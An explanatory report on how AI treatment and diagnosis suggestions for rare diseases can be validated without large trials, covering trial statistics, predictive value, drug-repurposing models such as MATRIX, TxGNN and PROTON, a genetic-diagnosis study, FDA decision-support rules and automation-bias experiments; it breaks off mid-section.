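# Validating AI recommendations when large confirmatory trials are impossible: methods from rare-disease medicine

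## Why some treatment advice cannot be tested in a large trial

Doctors usually learn whether a treatment works from a confirmatory trial, which assigns patients to treatments at random and enrols enough of them to settle the question. Many rare diseases have too few patients for such a trial. US law calls a disease rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country, and an ultra-rare disease may have a few dozen known patients. According to the USC Schaeffer Center, there are as many as 10,000 rare diseases, and only about 5% have an approved treatment. AI systems now search existing medicines for drugs that might help these patients, but the doctors and families who receive the suggestions have no trial to consult and often cannot tell how the system reached its answer.

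CLIFAHDD (congenital contractures of the limbs and face, hypotonia, or weak muscle tone, and developmental delay) is one of these diseases. It is caused by a mutation in NALCN, the gene for a sodium channel in nerve cells. Up to 40 patients have been reported worldwide (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2024, *Case Report*). AI modelling and laboratory drug screening pointed to aprepitant, which cancer patients take for nausea, as a possible treatment. Cures Within Reach (2026), a nonprofit that pays for trials of existing drugs, is funding a first trial in San Antonio. The trial is open-label, meaning that patients and doctors know who is taking the drug. It can reveal side effects and perhaps early signs of improvement, but it cannot settle whether aprepitant works.

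### What randomisation and blinding protect against

A case from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota shows how persuasive an uncontrolled result can be. Jorie Kraus has DeSanto-Shinawi syndrome, in which a shortage of the protein made from the WAC gene delays a child's development. Her doctors asked an AI system for approved drugs that might raise the protein. It returned seven candidates, according to Delayed Gratification's *A new hope*, and the doctors chose clonazepam, a seizure medicine from the 1970s, which then raised the protein in a sample of her skin cells. Polikoff (2026) reports in *To Jorie, From Oliver* that Jorie took her first dose at 22 months old, was toddling behind a walker three days later, and was going up and down stairs within a week.

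A change this abrupt is hard to attribute to luck, but a 22-month-old is acquiring skills anyway, and many illnesses wax and wane by themselves. Patients also tend to start a new treatment when they are at their worst, so their next measurement is likely to be better whatever they take. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. Only a comparison with similar untreated patients can show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Jeremy Tanner, a neurologist who co-leads the aprepitant trial and has a daughter with CLIFAHDD, says in UT Health San Antonio's *Hope begins at home* (2025) that testing a treatment requires seeing the disease's natural course.

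The comparison can also be confounded. Children who get a new drug may also have milder mutations, more physiotherapy or parents with the means to reach a specialist clinic, and any of these could produce a difference that looks like an effect of the drug. Random assignment breaks the link between such advantages and the treatment, even for differences that nobody has thought to measure, although chance can still leave the groups unbalanced in a very small trial.

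People who expect a treatment to work tend to feel better and report more improvement, and parents do the same when they rate their children. Blinding keeps patients and assessors from knowing who got the drug, so expectation affects both groups equally. Silveira, Süffert and colleagues (2026), in *Meta‐Analysis*, pooled 13 trials of drugs for the severe itch that liver disease can cause and found that about 30% of patients on placebo had a clinically meaningful improvement. That improvement reflects both expectation and natural fluctuation, and without a control group, all of it would have looked like an effect of the drug.

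Clonazepam has been tested in a blinded trial for a different genetic condition. The drug had helped mice with only one working copy of the gene ARID1B, so van der Sluijs, Safai Pour and colleagues (2024), in *Clonazepam repurposing in ARID1B patients through conventional RCT and N-of-1 trials*, gave it to 16 people with ARID1B mutations. The patients took clonazepam for 22 days and placebo for 22 days, in random order. Of the 15 who completed both periods, parents judged that seven improved on clonazepam and two on placebo. Several parents described more speech or calmer behaviour. If everyone had taken the drug openly, with no placebo period, those seven improvements might have been mistaken for early evidence of an effective treatment.

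Six of the 15 patients got worse on clonazepam and none did on placebo, and tests of attention and coordination found no difference between the two periods. Three families wanted to continue, and the researchers gave each of those patients a second blinded comparison. It confirmed better sleep in two patients and perhaps a small change in behaviour in one. Another patient's scores rose in the final weeks, when her parents knew she was on the drug, and van der Sluijs and colleagues attribute the rise to expectation. They concluded that clonazepam has no added value for these patients.

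The trial had only fifteen patients, and the blinding was probably imperfect, since eight people felt tired on clonazepam and only two on placebo. The result also does not apply directly to Jorie, whose doctors were targeting a different gene. But it is a reason to distrust reports of clearer speech or calmer behaviour when everyone knows what the child is taking. Cures Within Reach's *Repurposing a Seizure Treatment for DeSanto-Shinawi Syndrome* (2026) describes a follow-up trial of clonazepam in that syndrome, with a single arm and no blinding. The trial will also measure WAC function, which parents' hopes are less likely to affect.

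### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose that 30% of patients improve on placebo, as in the itch trials, and 50% improve on the drug. Before the trial starts, its designers choose two error rates. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of finding a difference when the drug does nothing. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of finding the difference if it is real. *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a formula for the number of patients n in each arm. At these usual settings it is:

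n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two response rates and p̄ is their average. The constants 1.96 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for the 5% level and 80% power. With rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the bracket is 1.358 + 0.571 = 1.929. Squaring this gives 3.72, and dividing by 0.2² (0.04) gives 93. The trial needs about 93 patients per arm, or 186 in all, which is more than four times the number of people ever reported with CLIFAHDD.

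Trials of drugs with bigger effects need fewer patients, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference in response rates. The protocol *Fibrates for the treatment of cholestatic itch (FITCH)*, for a trial of bezafibrate, assumes response rates of 18% on placebo and 50% on the drug, so 38 patients per arm are enough. The formula can also give the power of a trial of fixed size, as in *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*. If all 40 CLIFAHDD patients enrolled, 20 in each arm, the trial would have about 25% power to distinguish a 50% response rate from a 30% one, so it would miss a drug that effective about three times out of four. For 80% power, the drug would have to raise the response rate from 30% to about 73%.

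Not all 40 would enrol. Van der Sluijs and colleagues approached 47 families and recruited 16 patients. They had planned for 20, and because only 15 finished, the trial's statistical power fell from 80% to 67%. Around 300 people are known to have DeSanto-Shinawi syndrome, so a 186-patient trial would have to recruit about 62% of them, from all over the world. Trials in which every patient takes the drug and the placebo in turn need fewer people, but they suit only stable conditions and drugs whose effects wear off. The USC Schaeffer Center lists further obstacles: patients with the same rare disease can differ greatly, slow diseases can take years to show an effect, and a placebo is hard to justify for someone who may die while waiting for treatment.

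### The testing gap and the checking gap

No trial has established whether following treatment advice for a rare disease like CLIFAHDD helps. When the advice comes from an AI, the person who must act on it often cannot examine the reasoning behind it either. Data from patients reduce the uncertainty about whether the advice works, but checking the reasoning requires an explanation that someone competent has time to go through.

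A treatment for Bachmann-Bupp syndrome cannot be tested in a large trial because only about 20 people are known to have the disease. It is caused by a mutation in a gene called ODC1 that leaves too much of one enzyme active. Two doctors, André Bachmann and Caleb Bupp, suggested DFMO, an old drug for sleeping sickness, because it blocks that enzyme. Another doctor can look up each step of this reasoning, so testing is the only gap. Every Cure, a nonprofit that searches for new uses of old drugs, describes a boy whose mother saw slow gains within weeks of his starting DFMO, but the hope for other patients rests on what Michigan State University's *Scientists Team Up to Unlock DFMO Drug Potential* (2026) calls "early observations".

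The reasoning behind an AI's reading of a mammogram is hard to check, but its results can be tested in a large trial. A radiologist can look at the same scan but cannot retrace how the network turned its pixels into a risk score. She has less need to, because researchers in Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their scans read with or without AI help and compared how many cancers each approach found.

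Both gaps were present when an AI system scored about 3,000 approved drugs against idiopathic multicentric Castleman disease, a dangerous immune disorder. Adalimumab, an arthritis drug, ranked first, according to Global Genes' *Every Cure Says First Life Saved with AI-Discovered Repurposed Medicine*. No one had tried it for this disease, and a high rank alone gives a haematologist no reasoning to check. The doctors weighed the score alongside other findings before giving the drug to a man entering hospice care, and Penn Medicine reports that he was almost two years into remission. Those findings narrowed the checking gap. His recovery narrowed the testing gap only a little, because patients who take a suggested drug and do not recover seldom make the news.

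How hard it is to check an AI recommendation depends on who is checking it. Jorie's doctors work with AI systems and could review the research on clonazepam. Rob Galloway, a British emergency physician whose daughter has the same syndrome, had no training that prepared him to judge the AI's role. He told Delayed Gratification that when he saw the story on television, he at first took that part for hype.

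### How far to believe a positive result

Advice with both gaps may still be right. How much confidence it deserves depends first on its prior probability, p: how likely a recommendation is to be right before any new evidence about it arrives. For AI advice, p depends largely on the track record of the Recommender, the AI system that produces the advice. A test then adds evidence, and two numbers describe the test. Its sensitivity, S, is the share of right recommendations that pass. Its false positive rate, F, is the share of wrong ones that pass anyway. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of passing recommendations that are right:

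PPV = pS / (pS + (1 − p)F)

Suppose an AI suggests 1,000 treatments, of which 50 would help patients (p = 0.05), and a test on patients' cells passes 80% of the good drugs and 10% of the useless ones. These figures are invented, but the pattern is general. Forty good drugs and 95 useless ones pass, so the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of passing drugs that would help, is 40/135, or about 30%. Most of the drugs that pass would not help patients, even though the test rejects 90% of the useless ones. If 30% of the suggestions were good, the same test would have a PPV of 77%.

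Laura Lambert, one of Jorie's doctors, worried that the skin-cell result might be a false positive, or that the drug might work in a dish but not in a child. Her team repeated the test, which guards against a laboratory fluke but not against the possibility that the drug consistently raises the protein in skin cells and does nothing for the brain.

The formula also applies to trials. S is the trial's power, and F is the chance that a useless drug gets a positive result, which is 2.5% at the usual two-sided 5% level. If one candidate drug in ten works, a positive result from the 186-patient trial is right about 78% of the time. A positive result from a trial with all 40 CLIFAHDD patients is right only a little over half the time. The smaller trial therefore misses most drugs that work, and its positive results are less likely to be right. An open-label trial with no control group has a higher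 F, because patients who would have improved anyway count as successes.

Much therefore depends on p, which a few trials can estimate only roughly. In February, Cures Within Reach (2026) announced six trials to validate AI predictions, three of them in rare or ultra-rare diseases.

### How guideline writers grade thin evidence

The experts who write treatment guidelines rarely have a figure for p. Many of them use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system in which a panel rates its certainty in the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts high and evidence from observational studies starts low. The panel then lowers the rating for bias, studies that disagree, patients or outcomes unlike the ones in question, small numbers, and signs that unwelcome results went unpublished. In a separate step,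 it makes a strong recommendation if it is confident that the benefits outweigh the harms, and a conditional one if it is not, as *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* explains.

These rules put rare diseases at a disadvantage. *Evidence evaluation in rare disease guidelines* (2025) gives the example of omphalocele, a defect of the abdominal wall in newborns. A systematic search found about 700 potentially relevant studies. Most were reports of individual cases, and fewer than ten were non-randomised trials.

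In *When Strong Recommendations Rest on Weak Evidence*, Jacobs, Booth and colleagues (2026) reviewed the US guidelines on apheresis, a procedure that removes harmful components from the blood and is often used for rare, acute conditions. Of 166 uses, 8% had high-quality evidence and 55% had low or very low-quality evidence. Yet 17 of the 55 strong recommendations were based on low or very low-quality evidence. GRADE allows this in exceptional cases, chiefly when the disease is serious, the likely benefit outweighs the harm and the alternatives are poor. Once a treatment is recommended, however, doctors find it hard to justify withholding it from half the patients in a trial. For 102 conditions, the evidence has not changed over five editions of the guidelines.

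Some critics think GRADE is too harsh on rare diseases. *Exploring the feasibility of using the ICER Evidence Rating Matrix* objects that the system penalises observational studies even when they enrol every patient with a condition. Such a study avoids picking favourable patients, but if they all took the drug, it has no untreated group, so natural fluctuation and expectation can still be mistaken for a drug effect. *Evidence evaluation in rare disease guidelines* proposes a grade of "strong" where experts agree and sources such as case series and registries point the same way. That seems too generous, since specialists who have watched the same uncontrolled recoveries will tend to agree whether or not the drug works. *Strategies for eliciting and synthesizing evidence for guidelines in rare diseases* describes a safer approach, which collects experts' unpublished observations systematically,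 adds registry data and evidence from related diseases, and still ties the strength of the advice to the quality of the evidence.

When no confirmatory trial is possible, experts can review the advice, and the Recommender can be tested across many patients. The other available methods are N-of-1 trials, in which one patient alternates between treatments in random order; off-label use, which means prescribing an approved drug in a way its approval doesn't cover; real-world evidence from routine records and registries; and early approval on the condition that proof follows.

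## How AI systems suggest treatments and diagnoses for rare diseases, and how often they are right

The AI search that led Jorie Kraus's doctors to clonazepam started from a single gene. Every Cure's system, MATRIX, instead scores thousands of existing drugs against every recognised disease, so even a little-studied disease gets a ranked list of candidates.

### From published facts to a ranked list of drugs

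For MATRIX, Every Cure merges existing medical databases into a knowledge graph, a network in which each drug, gene, protein or disease is a node and each known relationship is a link. The databases include DrugBank, which covers drugs and the proteins they act on; DisGeNET, which links genes to diseases; and ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of trials. One link might connect adalimumab to TNF, the inflammatory protein it blocks, and another might connect TNF to a disease. A short chain of such links can connect a drug to a disease when no direct link exists.

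The next step turns each node into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar nodes get similar numbers. Some of the numbers come from language models such as PubMedBERT, which was trained on medical papers. Others come from how the nodes are connected. Node2Vec, for example, takes many random walks from node to node and gives similar numbers to nodes that appear on the same walks.

Every Cure's engineers then train a classifier on drug-disease pairs for which they know whether the drug works. The classifier learns which patterns of numbers go with a working treatment and gives every other pair a score between 0 and 1. In the Castleman disease case, a drug that blocks TNF scored 0.83, while two known treatments scored 0.87 and 0.89, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Penn used an AI tool matched a patient's rare disease*. A score of 0.83 does not necessarily mean an 83%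 chance that the drug works. Every Cure calls the numbers "treatment probability scores" in its technical documentation, but it warns in a note accompanying its published scores that they indicate "biological plausibility, not repurposing potential".

Researchers at Harvard Medical School designed an earlier system, TxGNN, to handle diseases that have no known treatments. For these, TxGNN looks for other diseases with similar biology and applies what it has learned about their drugs, an approach called zero-shot prediction. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* describes predictions for 17,080 diseases and a separate module that shows the chain of links behind each prediction so that doctors can check it.

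Pesheva reports in *Researchers Harness AI to Repurpose Existing Drugs for Treatment of Rare Diseases* that TxGNN was nearly 50% better than the leading rival models at identifying candidate drugs. Its suggestions for three rare diseases that it had not seen in training also agreed with current medical knowledge. Neither result shows what share of its suggestions would help patients. A model can outperform its rivals and still be wrong most of the time, and many drugs that made biological sense have failed in trials.

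A full run of MATRIX covers about 75 million drug-disease pairs. It once took 100 days and now takes about 17 hours, according to Google Cloud's *Every Cure turns 4k existing drugs into a pipeline of new treatments*. Human review is much slower. Every Cure's physicians and scientists took a year to review the top 6,000 predictions, about one in every 12,500 pairs. According to Every Cure's *2025 Annual Report*, 99 of the roughly 8,000 opportunities assessed to date went on to a medical review, and 16 to a deeper one. A council of outside scientists endorsed 11, and nine are now active programmes.

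Every Cure also takes ideas from doctors, researchers and patients, so not all of those nine programmes are AI discoveries. Two doctors, for example, came up with the idea of using DFMO for Bachmann-Bupp syndrome. The figure of nine in 8,000 also doesn't measure accuracy, because the reviewers consider how many patients a drug would help and whether a programme is feasible, and so may turn down drugs that work. Every Cure uses their verdicts to retrain the ranking algorithms, which should bring the scores closer to expert opinion. That is useful as long as the experts are right, but it does not train the algorithms on patient outcomes.

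### Why most high-scoring pairs can be wrong

Very few of the 75 million pairs can be real treatments. Suppose that 7,500 are, or one in 10,000. Suppose also that a model flags 90% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 99.9% of the rest (its specificity). It then flags 6,750 real treatments. It also flags 0.1% of the other 74,992,500 pairs, which is about 74,993. By the formula for positive predictive value (PPV):

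PPV = 6,750 / (6,750 + 74,993) ≈ 8%

Eleven out of twelve flagged pairs would be wrong, even though the model makes a mistake on only one useless pair in a thousand.

Nobody knows how many of the pairs are real treatments, and the PPV depends heavily on that number and on the share of useless pairs the model rejects. The PPV would be 47% if there were 75,000 real treatments instead of 7,500, or if there were still 7,500 but the model rejected 99.99% of useless pairs. The reviewers also start at the top of the list, where real treatments should be more common, so the first 6,000 pairs could be much more likely to be real treatments than the average flagged pair.

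The most common measure of these models, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), gives little idea of how good the top of the list is. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real treatment scores higher than a randomly chosen useless pair. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Every Cure's *Deep dive* on its testing methods explains that with an AUROC of 0.9, the average real treatment ranks in the top 10% of pairs. The top 10% of 75 million pairs is 7.5 million, which would take 1,250 years to review at 6,000 a year.

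*Drug-disease networks and drug repurposing* (Polanco and Newman, 2025) shows that an algorithm that ranks treatments better overall can be much less accurate in its top predictions. Polanco and Newman built a network of 2,620 drugs, 1,669 diseases and 8,946 known treatments, hid a random tenth of the treatments, and tested how well 16 algorithms could pick them out from more than four million unlinked drug-disease pairs. The algorithm with the highest AUROC, a measure of overall ranking, scored 0.949, and about 27 of its top 100 predictions were hidden treatments. A simpler algorithm with an AUROC of 0.835 found about 73 in its top 100.

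However, a doctor should not expect 73% for a rare disease. All the hidden treatments were already in medical use. The algorithms used only data on which drugs treat which diseases, so they would have no basis for suggesting a drug for a disease with no known treatment.

### Tests on treatments that are already known

Tests in which researchers hide known treatments and ask a model to find them can also be too easy, because clues to the answer may remain in the training data, a problem called leakage. If researchers hide the link between a drug and one form of asthma but leave in its link to another form, the model can infer the hidden link from the remaining one without finding anything new.

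*Time-resolved evaluation of compound repositioning predictions on a text-mined knowledge network* compares the usual test of a treatment-prediction algorithm with a harder one. In the usual test, the researchers hid known treatments from the algorithm, and its average AUROC was 0.95. In the harder test, they rebuilt the network as it would have stood in various past years and had the algorithm predict treatments that scientists described only later. The best AUROC was 0.797. Some of the drop may be because the older networks contained less data, but predicting later discoveries is much closer to what patients with an untreated disease need.

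Every Cure takes several precautions against inflated results. It removes the drug-disease pairs used for training before it calculates its measures, and it checks whether MATRIX ranks treatments that succeeded in recent clinical trials near the top, but not those that failed. It also checks for "frequent flyers", drugs or diseases that score high almost everywhere and so crowd out the rest. Its measure of variety among drugs is 0 if a single drug fills all the top places and 1 if every drug appears equally often. Information about the treatments hidden for testing could still leak in through the language models, since PubMedBERT was trained on papers that may discuss them.

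In *Graph AI generates neurological hypotheses validated in molecular, organoid, and clinical systems*, Noori, Polonuer and colleagues (2025) tested PROTON, an AI model for neurological diseases, and guarded against leakage more carefully than most developers. For each of 17 diseases, they deleted every link between a drug and that disease or its close relatives, then retrained the model from scratch and used it to rank 8,160 drugs. On average, the top 5% of the ranking contained 48% of the drugs already known for the disease, and the top 10% contained 76%, compared with 5% and 10% expected from a random ranking.

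PROTON therefore narrows the search a good deal, but the 48% is the share of known drugs that the model finds (its recall), not the share of its suggestions that work. The top 5% contains 408 drugs, so if a disease has ten known drugs and five of them are on that list, the list also contains 403 others. The results varied widely between diseases, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. Some of the "known" drugs were in late-stage trials, which do not always succeed.

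Rare diseases are likely to be the hardest cases. Noori and colleagues warn that data on them are sparse and that models like PROTON may favour genes and drugs with many links, which are often just the most studied ones. Researchers also tend not to publish negative results, so the graph lacks many of the failures a model could learn from.

### When a hit is not a treatment that works

Another way to test a model is to check its new predictions against existing evidence. Abo-Dahab, Hernandez and Arechiga Duran (2026), in *Pharmacology Knowledge Graphs*, checked the 14 highest-ranked drug-disease pairs that were missing from their training data. Six of them (43%) were correct, and all six were already supported by approvals, trials or routine practice. For example, US regulators approved dabigatran for pulmonary embolism in 2014, and doctors have long given pantoprazole for stomach ulcers.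 The model also paired methotrexate with "immune system diseases", a category that includes rheumatoid arthritis, for which it is a standard treatment. Finding known treatments that are missing from a database is much easier than finding a treatment that no doctor has tried.

Abo-Dahab and colleagues acknowledge that leakage may have inflated their results. They had no reliable dates for the drug-disease links, so they split the links between training and testing at random. They are also generous in describing a lower-ranked prediction, etrasimod for eczema, as perhaps the most interesting. In a placebo-controlled trial, etrasimod missed its primary endpoint, the main result chosen for judging the drug. More patients on the higher dose than on placebo ended up with clear or almost clear skin, so the drug may yet prove useful, but the trial is at best weak support for the prediction.

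Some benchmarks count a drug as a correct answer without any evidence that it works. *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs* (Wu, Barron and colleagues, 2026) uses a COVID-19 test in which models rank 3,118 drugs using research from before 2020. A drug counts as a hit if it entered a COVID-19 trial by July 2021, as 279 of them did. Hydroxychloroquine, which went into many trials and did not save lives, would count as much as dexamethasone, which did. The benchmark measures how well a model forecasts which drugs researchers will try, so a high score may not show that it can identify drugs that work.

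Noori and colleagues compared some of PROTON's predictions with what happened to patients. They picked eight widely prescribed drugs, all approved for other conditions, from its top 60 for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. Using the records of 610,524 people, they compared dementia risk between patients who took each drug and patients with the same condition who did not. Five drugs were associated with a lower risk. The other three, ramipril, rosuvastatin and ezetimibe, showed no significant association.

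Five of the eight drugs were associated with a lower risk of dementia, but that does not mean PROTON is right five times out of eight. The strongest association, a 37% lower risk, was for aflibercept, which doctors inject into the eye to treat macular degeneration. Patients who are well enough to keep coming back for injections may be less likely to develop dementia anyway, and the researchers adjusted only for age and sex. The lack of an association for the other three drugs does not prove that they don't work, but it does show that a place in the top 60 does not guarantee an association with lower risk.

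### Two suggestions that reached patients

Adalimumab for Castleman disease is the best-known suggestion from Every Cure's line of research, and it came from a model of the same general kind as MATRIX. *Identifying and Targeting TNF Signaling in Idiopathic Multicentric Castleman Disease* (Mumau, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model ranked adalimumab highest after the IL-6 inhibitors, a class that includes the only drug approved in the US for the disease. Separately, blood from 26 patients showed more TNF activity than blood from 15 healthy people. When the researchers stimulated one type of immune cell in the laboratory, 43% of the patients' cells produced TNF, compared with 17% of the healthy people's. Because adalimumab blocks TNF, these results gave doctors a good reason to try it even without the AI's score.

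The patient had relapsed five times and was entering hospice care. Within 60 days of starting adalimumab, his platelet count, inflammatory markers and organ function had recovered. He then had his longest remission since diagnosis.

This is stronger evidence than most stories about a single patient. A placebo effect is unlikely to restore a platelet count, and the man's earlier relapses give some idea of what would have happened without a new drug. However, he began adalimumab when he was very ill, so regression toward the mean may explain part of the recovery. He also kept taking a BTK inhibitor and other medicines that act on the immune system. These had failed to prevent his last relapse, but they might have helped him recover from it, or adalimumab might work only alongside them.

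Even if adalimumab caused the remission, we can learn almost nothing from one patient about how many others it would help. With one success in one attempt, the 95% confidence interval for the response rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The approved drug, siltuximab, works in 40–50% of patients, so adalimumab could be much better or much worse. We can learn even less from this case about how often the AI is right. Mumau and colleagues call for studies of TNF inhibitors in larger groups of patients.

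COVID-19 had enough patients for researchers to test an AI suggestion properly. On 4 February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI, a company that uses AI to discover drugs, proposed baricitinib, an arthritis medicine, as a treatment. In November, after a trial called ACTT-2, US regulators authorised it for emergency use with the antiviral drug remdesivir. A second trial, COV-BARRIER, compared baricitinib with placebo in 1,525 hospital patients and found 38% fewer deaths with baricitinib, according to BenevolentAI (2021).

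The benefit was smaller in RECOVERY, a large British trial in which baricitinib reduced deaths by 13% on top of the effect of dexamethasone, according to BioWorld. The RECOVERY Collaborative Group (2022), in *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, pooled this result with those of earlier trials and estimated that baricitinib and similar drugs reduce deaths among hospital patients by about a fifth. The AI suggestion was right, but the benefit in COV-BARRIER alone was nearly twice this pooled estimate.

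For some outcomes, the effect was even smaller. Among patients not yet on a ventilator, 16% of those given baricitinib later needed one or died, compared with 17% of those not given it, according to the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 21,600 patients in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of exactly one percentage point. If an AI suggests a drug with an effect that small for a disease with 40 patients, a trial cannot confirm that the drug works.

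Baricitinib is an example of an AI finding a useful drug quickly, but one example is not enough to estimate how often this happens. That would require a list of suggestions made in advance, including those that failed or that nobody followed up.

### Diagnoses, which a laboratory can confirm

An AI's genetic diagnosis is easier to check because experts can examine the evidence for a particular mutation and a laboratory can confirm that the patient has it. Diagnosis also has plenty of room to improve, since roughly half of people with rare diseases have no clear genetic diagnosis even after extensive testing.

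In a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2026, researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model, o3 Deep Research, to re-examine cases that specialists had failed to solve. According to OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), the model received a file on each patient with identifying details removed. The file described the symptoms in standard terms and listed the patient's genetic variants, with each one's rarity and possible effect on a protein. Most files also included genetic data from both parents.

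The model had to propose the most plausible genetic cause and give its evidence, so that experts could check the reasoning. At least two members of the team reviewed each candidate. The team counted a candidate as a diagnosis only if the variant met the standard criteria for causing disease, a certified laboratory confirmed it, and the patient's doctors gave the family the result.

The team first tried the method on cases with known answers. In a set of 51 patients with various rare conditions, o3 identified the right gene and variant in both runs for 48 (94%). In a set of 57 neuromuscular cases, it gave the right diagnosis both times for 45 (79%). In a third set of 15 patients, whose DNA had been sequenced in longer stretches, it identified the right gene for all 15 and both disease-causing variants for 12. These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy slightly, because the researchers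 used the same cases to improve their prompts.

The unsolved cases were much harder. The model's leads resulted in diagnoses in 18 of 376 cases (4.8%). These were 10 of 100 children with neurodevelopmental conditions, 4 of 61 cases of neuromuscular disease, 2 of 15 cases of early psychosis and 2 of 200 sudden unexpected deaths in children. Seven of the 18 had already been diagnosed elsewhere, but the diagnosis was missing from the records that the team reviewed. The other 11 diagnoses were new (2.9% of all cases). The seven earlier diagnoses still count in the model's favour, because it reached the same answers as other experts without access to theirs.

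One of the 18 was a woman called Kyra, whose muscles began to weaken when she was nine. She learned the cause about a week before her 28th birthday. In another case, o3 suggested that a child with early psychosis was missing a piece of chromosome 22. The deletion was not in the list of variants, but the model inferred it from a run of poor-quality readings and the child's symptoms. Further sequencing confirmed the deletion.

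A yield of 4.8% does not mean that the model was wrong about the other 95% of cases, because some of those patients may have a disease with no single genetic cause or a mutation that the files did not contain. Specialists had already reviewed the cases, and researchers tend to find diagnoses in fewer than 10% of heavily reviewed cases in similar studies. Newer models may do better than o3. OpenAI mentions GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model, but the study did not test it.

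The researchers also did not measure time, cost, or how many wrong leads the experts had to examine for each right one. If o3 had offered one lead per case, about 19 out of 20 would have ended without a diagnosis. Checking them might be a good use of a specialist's time if it takes ten minutes to dismiss a wrong lead, but probably not if it takes a day.

Reviewers might reduce their work by using the model's own confidence scores to decide where to start. The researchers ran o3 more than once on each solved case and took its lowest score. This averaged 85.6 when the model was consistently right and 42.1 when it was wrong or gave no answer. These are averages, so some wrong answers may still have had high scores. The scores are also not calibrated, so a score of 85 does not imply an 85% chance of being right. And the reviewers could see the scores when they assessed the unsolved cases, so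 they may have judged confident answers more favorably than the evidence justified.

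## What reviewers catch when they check AI advice

When o3 proposed a genetic diagnosis, at least two experts reviewed it and a laboratory then confirmed the mutation. No laboratory can confirm that an untested treatment will help a patient, so much more depends on the doctor who reviews the suggestion. A 2016 US law also relies on this kind of review, exempting software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device if those professionals can review the basis of its advice for themselves.

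### The independent-review rule in US law

The software has to meet four criteria, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It must not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as heart traces and genetic sequences. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and published studies. It must support a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement. Finally, it must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

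Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device. A product that interpreted lists of genetic variants, as o3 did, would fail the first criterion. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients or their carers also counts as a device.

FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. In the 2022 version, FDA expected software to offer a list of options, even when only one made sense. FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington, a law firm, points out that FDA does not explain how developers should decide what is clinically appropriate, or how products such as medical chatbots for doctors could meet the criteria. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical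 Practice*, FDA has also become more tolerant of risk scores, such as a patient's chance of future heart trouble.

To make independent review possible, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient information. For a rare disease, the clinical studies may not exist. Without them, a doctor who receives a high score for an untried drug can read how the developers built the model, but not how often its high scores are right.

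FDA says software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the advice. For example, it would regulate software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it, and says this gets worse under time pressure. Cooley objects that FDA's only citation for automation bias is a 2004 aeronautics article.

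Newer evidence partly supports FDA. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. About 7% of the time, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Under a time limit, this was no more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts relied more on the AI. Earlier studies conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on automation.

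Jorie Kraus's doctors had time to repeat a laboratory test before they gave her clonazepam, but many doctors would have to review such a suggestion during a short appointment.

### Errors that doctors miss and good advice they reject

The most direct way to test whether doctors catch an AI's errors is to plant some. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that did this in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered advice, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors for three of the six patients.

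Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These scores cover all six patients, so if the errors did not lower scores on the three patients with sound advice, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so we cannot tell whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

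Experienced doctors are better at resisting wrong advice, but they don't do so reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

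These experiments were designed to make doctors accept wrong advice. Doctors can also reject correct advice, and leaving a disease untreated may harm the patient just as much. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them the answers of an AI assistant called CORA, with its sources, and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

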